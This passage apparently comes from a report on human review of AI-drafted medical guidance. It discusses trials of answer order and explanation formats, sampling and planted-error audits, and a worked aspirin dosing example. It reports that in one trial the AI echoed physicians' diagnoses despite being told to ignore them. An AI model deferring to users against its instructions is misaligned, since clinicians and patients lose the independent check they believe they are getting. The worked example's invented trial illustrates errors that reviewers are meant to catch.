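*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared using AI before and after making a diagnosis. The trial gave 70 US physicians an hour each to work through up to six written cases. One group of 27 saw a customised GPT-4 system's diagnoses before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as PubMed, then pasted their answers into the system and revised them.

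| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval –1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. Judging first therefore showed no advantage here and may have been a disadvantage.

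However, the design doesn't isolate the effect of order. When physicians answered first, the AI read their answers before giving its own and tended to agree with them, even though the researchers had told it to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's output in 48% of physician-first cases but only 3% of AI-first cases. The physician-first group therefore often received a less independent second opinion, which alone could explain its lower score.

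Both groups could also see a synthesis in which the AI compared its reasoning with the physician's and criticised each diagnosis. This may have encouraged careful thought whichever order people worked in. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice. The AI was usually right and did better than physicians working alone, so physicians would generally have gained by deferring to it. Testing whether judging first protects people from bad advice would require more AI errors.

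*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of order. Each of 153 primary care physicians saw 12 photographs of skin conditions, with predictions from an AI image classifier that was right about 79% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to answer before or after seeing the prediction. The classifier had no access to the physicians' answers, so they couldn't influence its predictions. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

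Final accuracy was about the same whether the physicians or the AI answered first, but more physicians counted as "deferential" when the AI went first. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, among those who also saw a written explanation from a language model. Xu and colleagues take this as clear evidence for having clinicians answer first.

The evidence seems weaker than that. The experiment had eight groups of only about 19 physicians each, so a rise of 19 points amounts to about four people. The definition of "deferential" is also a problem, because it covers anyone whose correct answers all came on cases that the AI got right. Without help, these physicians named the right condition first only 11.5% of the time. If the two or three cases the AI got wrong were of average difficulty, a physician who ignored the AI completely would have about a 74% chance of getting none of them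 right, and could then count as deferential.

However, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. Doctors who have already settled on an answer may ignore good advice as well as bad.

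Having reviewers write their own answer before reading the draft probably suits approval better than diagnosis, because an approver's main task is to find errors in the draft. It also adds little time for a short recommendation. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the physician-first group averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the AI-first group. Writing an independent answer to a whole guideline would take far longer, so a producer might ask only for the dose, the eligible patients and the main harms. The reviewer should also keep those notes away from any AI that will later check the draft, because the AI may just agree with her.

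### When explanations help and when they mislead

An explanation can help a reviewer find the weak step in an argument, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Xu and colleagues saw both effects when 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI correctly classified ten of the 12 photographs each person saw. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some people also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V.

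| What people saw with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | +8.6 points | –14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | –15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | –17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | –21.1 points |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They gave the best average results only because the AI was usually right. On these figures, a written explanation is better than a prediction alone only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

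The wrong explanations applied real criteria for melanoma, such as an irregular border, to features that were faint or ambiguous in the photograph, and rarely contained anything made up. A reader who checked only whether the criteria were genuine would have found no mistake. The same could happen in a guideline if a model correctly states the rules for lowering the certainty of evidence but applies them to the wrong weakness in a trial.

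The prediction alone raised physicians' accuracy the most, by 25.8 points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it the least, by 17.7 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same two figures from the journal version. One benefit of written explanations was that physicians who saw them were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong.

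Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians were resilient to wrong AI predictions, because these barely changed their accuracy. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's would still appear resilient by this measure. Medical students relied more on the AI in the same task, which does suggest that expertise offers some protection.

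Explanations worked better for specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Individually, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The format of the AI's output also affects reviewers' accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

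The paper's explanation is that visible reasoning helps physicians find the model's errors, but its figures offer limited support for this. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the plain answer. The reasoning seems to have helped mostly by persuading them to accept correct diagnoses. The step-by-step version was also right slightly more often (80% against 75%), but it kept its advantage after the researchers adjusted for this.

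The list of five diagnoses did worst at preventing errors. When its top suggestion was wrong, radiologists chose that suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so the reader stops thinking of other possibilities. A tidy evidence table could have the same effect on a guideline panel.

An approver can protect herself by asking for evidence she can check instead of an argument she can only find convincing. Zhang and Fu propose that each AI-drafted recommendation come with an "evidence bundle". This would contain:

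- citations to the exact studies included
- a table of their designs, results and limitations, with links to the passages the system used
- a map showing which evidence supports each statement in the rationale
- a note on which databases, dates and languages the search covered, and what it could not reach.

The links lead only to passages the system selected, so they won't reveal a result on bleeding that it missed. The note on the search helps a little with omissions, because the reviewer can see that the system didn't search trial registries or paywalled papers.

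### Checking where errors are most likely

A reviewer who can't check everything should start with the items that are most often wrong and do the most harm. Zhang and Fu designed a short checklist for Quicker on this principle. A person would:

- confirm whether a sample of borderline studies meets the eligibility criteria
- check the main outcomes and key results extracted from the most influential trials
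- review the risk-of-bias ratings, looking especially for selective reporting and missing data
- confirm that each recommendation agrees with its evidence bundle.

Each check targets a known weakness, such as the system's trouble with extracting numbers. Targeted checks might save reviewers effort. In the aspirin review, nine of the 77 trials supplied 80% of the women, so a reviewer who checked those nine would cover most of the data behind the main result. She would still need to look elsewhere for rare harms, which the large trials may not have reported.

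Like GUIDE's alerts, the sample of borderline studies will miss a relevant trial that the system confidently rejects. The sample should therefore also include a few confidently rejected studies.

Zhang and Fu also suggest setting minimum standards for each stage before work begins, such as the lowest acceptable sensitivity for screening. If a stage fell below its standard, the process would stop instead of passing the results on. Someone would have to keep a set of correct answers to measure against and update it for each new subject.

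No evidence supports these proposals yet. Zhang and Fu had no access to Quicker, did not test their proposals, and describe them as hypotheses. They expect the checks to cause delays and increase reviewers' workload and computing costs. Their reasoning is sound, but a checklist built on one system's weaknesses could misdirect reviewers when a producer changes the model.

### What a random sample can miss

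Many organisations check quality by reading a random 10% of the items. This works poorly when errors are rare. Suppose an AI system extracts 300 items from trial reports and gets six of them wrong. A reviewer picks 30 items at random and checks each one perfectly. The chance that her sample contains none of the errors is:

(270/300) × (269/299) × (268/298) × (267/297) × (266/296) × (265/295) ≈ 0.53

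If six of 300 items contain errors and a reviewer checks 30 at random, she has a 53% chance of finding nothing wrong, even if she notices every error in the items she checks. She might then approve the whole set. If she notices only 70% of the errors in front of her, that chance rises to about 65%. She would have to check 117 items to have a 95% chance of including at least one error.

A random sample of 30 contains an average of 0.6 of the table's six errors, so even a reader who catches every error in it usually leaves five or six in the table. Random sampling estimates how often a system goes wrong, and a producer that wants clean data has to check the rest after a bad sample.

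Targeted checking catches more errors than random checking if the guideline producer knows where errors tend to occur. Suppose a set of 300 items contains six errors, five of them among the 60 results for the main outcomes. A reviewer who checks those 60 results can correct five errors, whereas a random sample of 60 items would contain about one. But she would miss the error among the other 240 items, and if her idea of where errors occur is out of date, she might miss most of the errors. It is therefore sensible to also check a small random sample of the items outside the target group, which over many guidelines will show whether errors really are rare there.

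### Measuring the reviewers

Most producers know how many drafts their reviewers approve but not how many errors those reviewers miss. Planting errors is one way to find out. Airports test security staff this way by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. In a guideline office, an audit coordinator could alter a few statements in a draft, keep a list of the changes, and count how many the reviewer reports.

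Planted errors should resemble real ones, so some should be omissions. If the coordinator plants only wrong numbers, reviewers will become good at finding wrong numbers and the office will overestimate their skill. It also makes sense to combine results over many drafts before drawing conclusions about a reviewer, because small counts give imprecise estimates. A reviewer who finds 14 of 20 planted errors has caught 70%, but her true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. If she finds 70 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 60% to 79%.

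A planted error could do serious harm if it reached published guidance. The coordinator should plant errors only in a separate copy that the publishing system can't release, and transfer the reviewer's corrections of real errors to the real draft. Reviewers should know that audits take place, but not when. Otherwise they may reasonably feel tricked, and some may stop trusting the office's drafts because of errors that were planted deliberately.

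Researchers have used planted errors to test clinicians, but the evidence for using them to routinely audit people who approve guidance comes from outside medicine.

Another remedy is to make reviewers record why they accepted an item. A reviewer who has to write "7.7% and 9.4%, ratio 0.82, checked against the pooled results" must open the source and do the division. The form has to require details she can find only in the source, such as the page number and the value, because a busy reviewer will type "agreed" in a comment box. Zhang and Fu recommend keeping a log of validation actions so that people can trace errors later. No one has tested whether written reasons also help reviewers of AI drafts catch more errors. Filling in the form for 300 items could use up the time that AI saved, so it is better suited to a few important items, such as doses.

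Review by two independent readers is already familiar in medicine. In evidence reviews, two people often screen studies separately, and in many countries two people read each mammogram. The readers must not see each other's marks, because otherwise the second will tend to agree with the first. Using two readers takes nearly twice the staff time.

With two readers, a team can also estimate how many errors remain, using a method ecologists developed for counting animals. Suppose one reader finds 12 errors in a draft and the other finds 10, including six that the first reader also found. The second reader found six of the first reader's 12, which suggests that she catches about half of all errors. Her 10 errors would then be half of the total, so the draft probably contained about 20. Together the readers found 16 different errors, which leaves about four.

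This estimate assumes that what one reader misses is unrelated to what the other misses. If both tend to miss omissions, they will find many of the same errors and the estimate will be too low. Choosing readers with different training, such as a pharmacist and a statistician, should reduce the problem.

All these checks depend on reviewers having enough time. If a committee chair needs 15 minutes to examine a decision-support rule, forty rules will take her ten hours. A limit of eight rules per two-hour meeting would spread them over five meetings. Airlines limit pilots' working hours to reduce fatigue, but nobody seems to have established how many AI-drafted recommendations a person can review in a day before she starts missing more errors. An office that plants errors in drafts could find out by comparing the share caught at the start and end of each session. Limits would delay approvals,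 and a strict limit on urgent safety warnings could do more harm than a tired reviewer.

### One dosing recommendation from draft to approval

A hypothetical guideline body asks an AI system to draft its recommendation on aspirin, using the evidence from the WHO review. The draft recommends 75 mcg a day for pregnant women at risk of pre-eclampsia. According to the draft, aspirin reduces the risk by 18%, and a trial comparing this dose with a higher one found no difference in bleeding.

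This short draft has five faults. The unit is wrong, and "at risk" could include the low-risk women whom WHO's panel left out. "Reduces" is too strong for evidence of moderate certainty and should be "probably reduces". The trial it mentions comparing doses doesn't exist. The draft also leaves out the small apparent increase in heavy bleeding after birth.

| Step | Who does it | What it should catch |
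|---|---|---|
| Write down the expected dose, eligible women and main harms before opening the draft | A pharmacist and an obstetrician, separately | The wrong unit, the vague population and the missing harm |
| Check the dose against a permitted range, and each cited trial against the list of included studies | Ordinary software | The wrong unit and the invented trial |
| Mark doubtful statements for extra checking | A model from another company | Possibly "reduces" |
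| Compare every number and every claim of certainty with its source, and record where it was | An evidence reviewer | "Reduces", the invented trial and any wrong figures |
| Decide who should be offered aspirin and how to describe the trade-off | The guideline panel | A choice about values that the AI made while drafting |
| Compare the final text with the version the panel agreed, and read the record of checks | The approver | Changes made after review, and checks that nobody did |

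The pharmacist and the obstetrician work from the evidence tables, not from the AI's summary. Suppose the pharmacist writes "75 mg, moderate or high risk, bleeding" and the obstetrician writes the same but with a dose of 150 mg. Both will notice that the draft's 75 mcg is wrong, and their disagreement shows that the panel needs to decide the dose. A reviewer who had started from the draft might have corrected the unit without questioning the dose.

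The software is the most dependable check on the unit because fatigue doesn't affect it, but only if someone has set the range correctly. A limit of "no more than 150 mg" would let 75 mcg through, so the range needs a lower limit too.

The model from the other company can add items to the evidence reviewer's list but can't remove any. Even if it approves the whole draft, the reviewer still checks every number. She opens the guideline's evidence table, finds that the certainty for pre-eclampsia is moderate, and changes the verb to match. She then looks for the trial comparing doses, but it isn't on the list of studies. She deletes the claim and tells the panel that the comparison is missing, because its absence affects how confidently anyone can choose 75 mg.

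The panel receives the corrected draft and the notes the pharmacist and obstetrician wrote beforehand. It decides to limit the recommendation to women at moderate or high risk and adds advice on discussing bleeding. An editor then shortens the text for publication. The earlier readers won't see this version, so the approver compares it with the panel's wording in case "probably reduces" has become "reduces" again. She should refuse to sign if the two differ in meaning or if the record shows that nobody opened the sources.

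Suppose the pharmacist and the obstetrician each spend 20 minutes on one recommendation, the evidence reviewer two hours and the approver ten minutes. That is nearly three hours, or about 85 hours for a guideline with 30 recommendations, not counting the panel's time. A producer could reasonably keep the full sequence for recommendations that set a dose, name a contraindication or introduce a treatment, and use only the software and one reader for the others.
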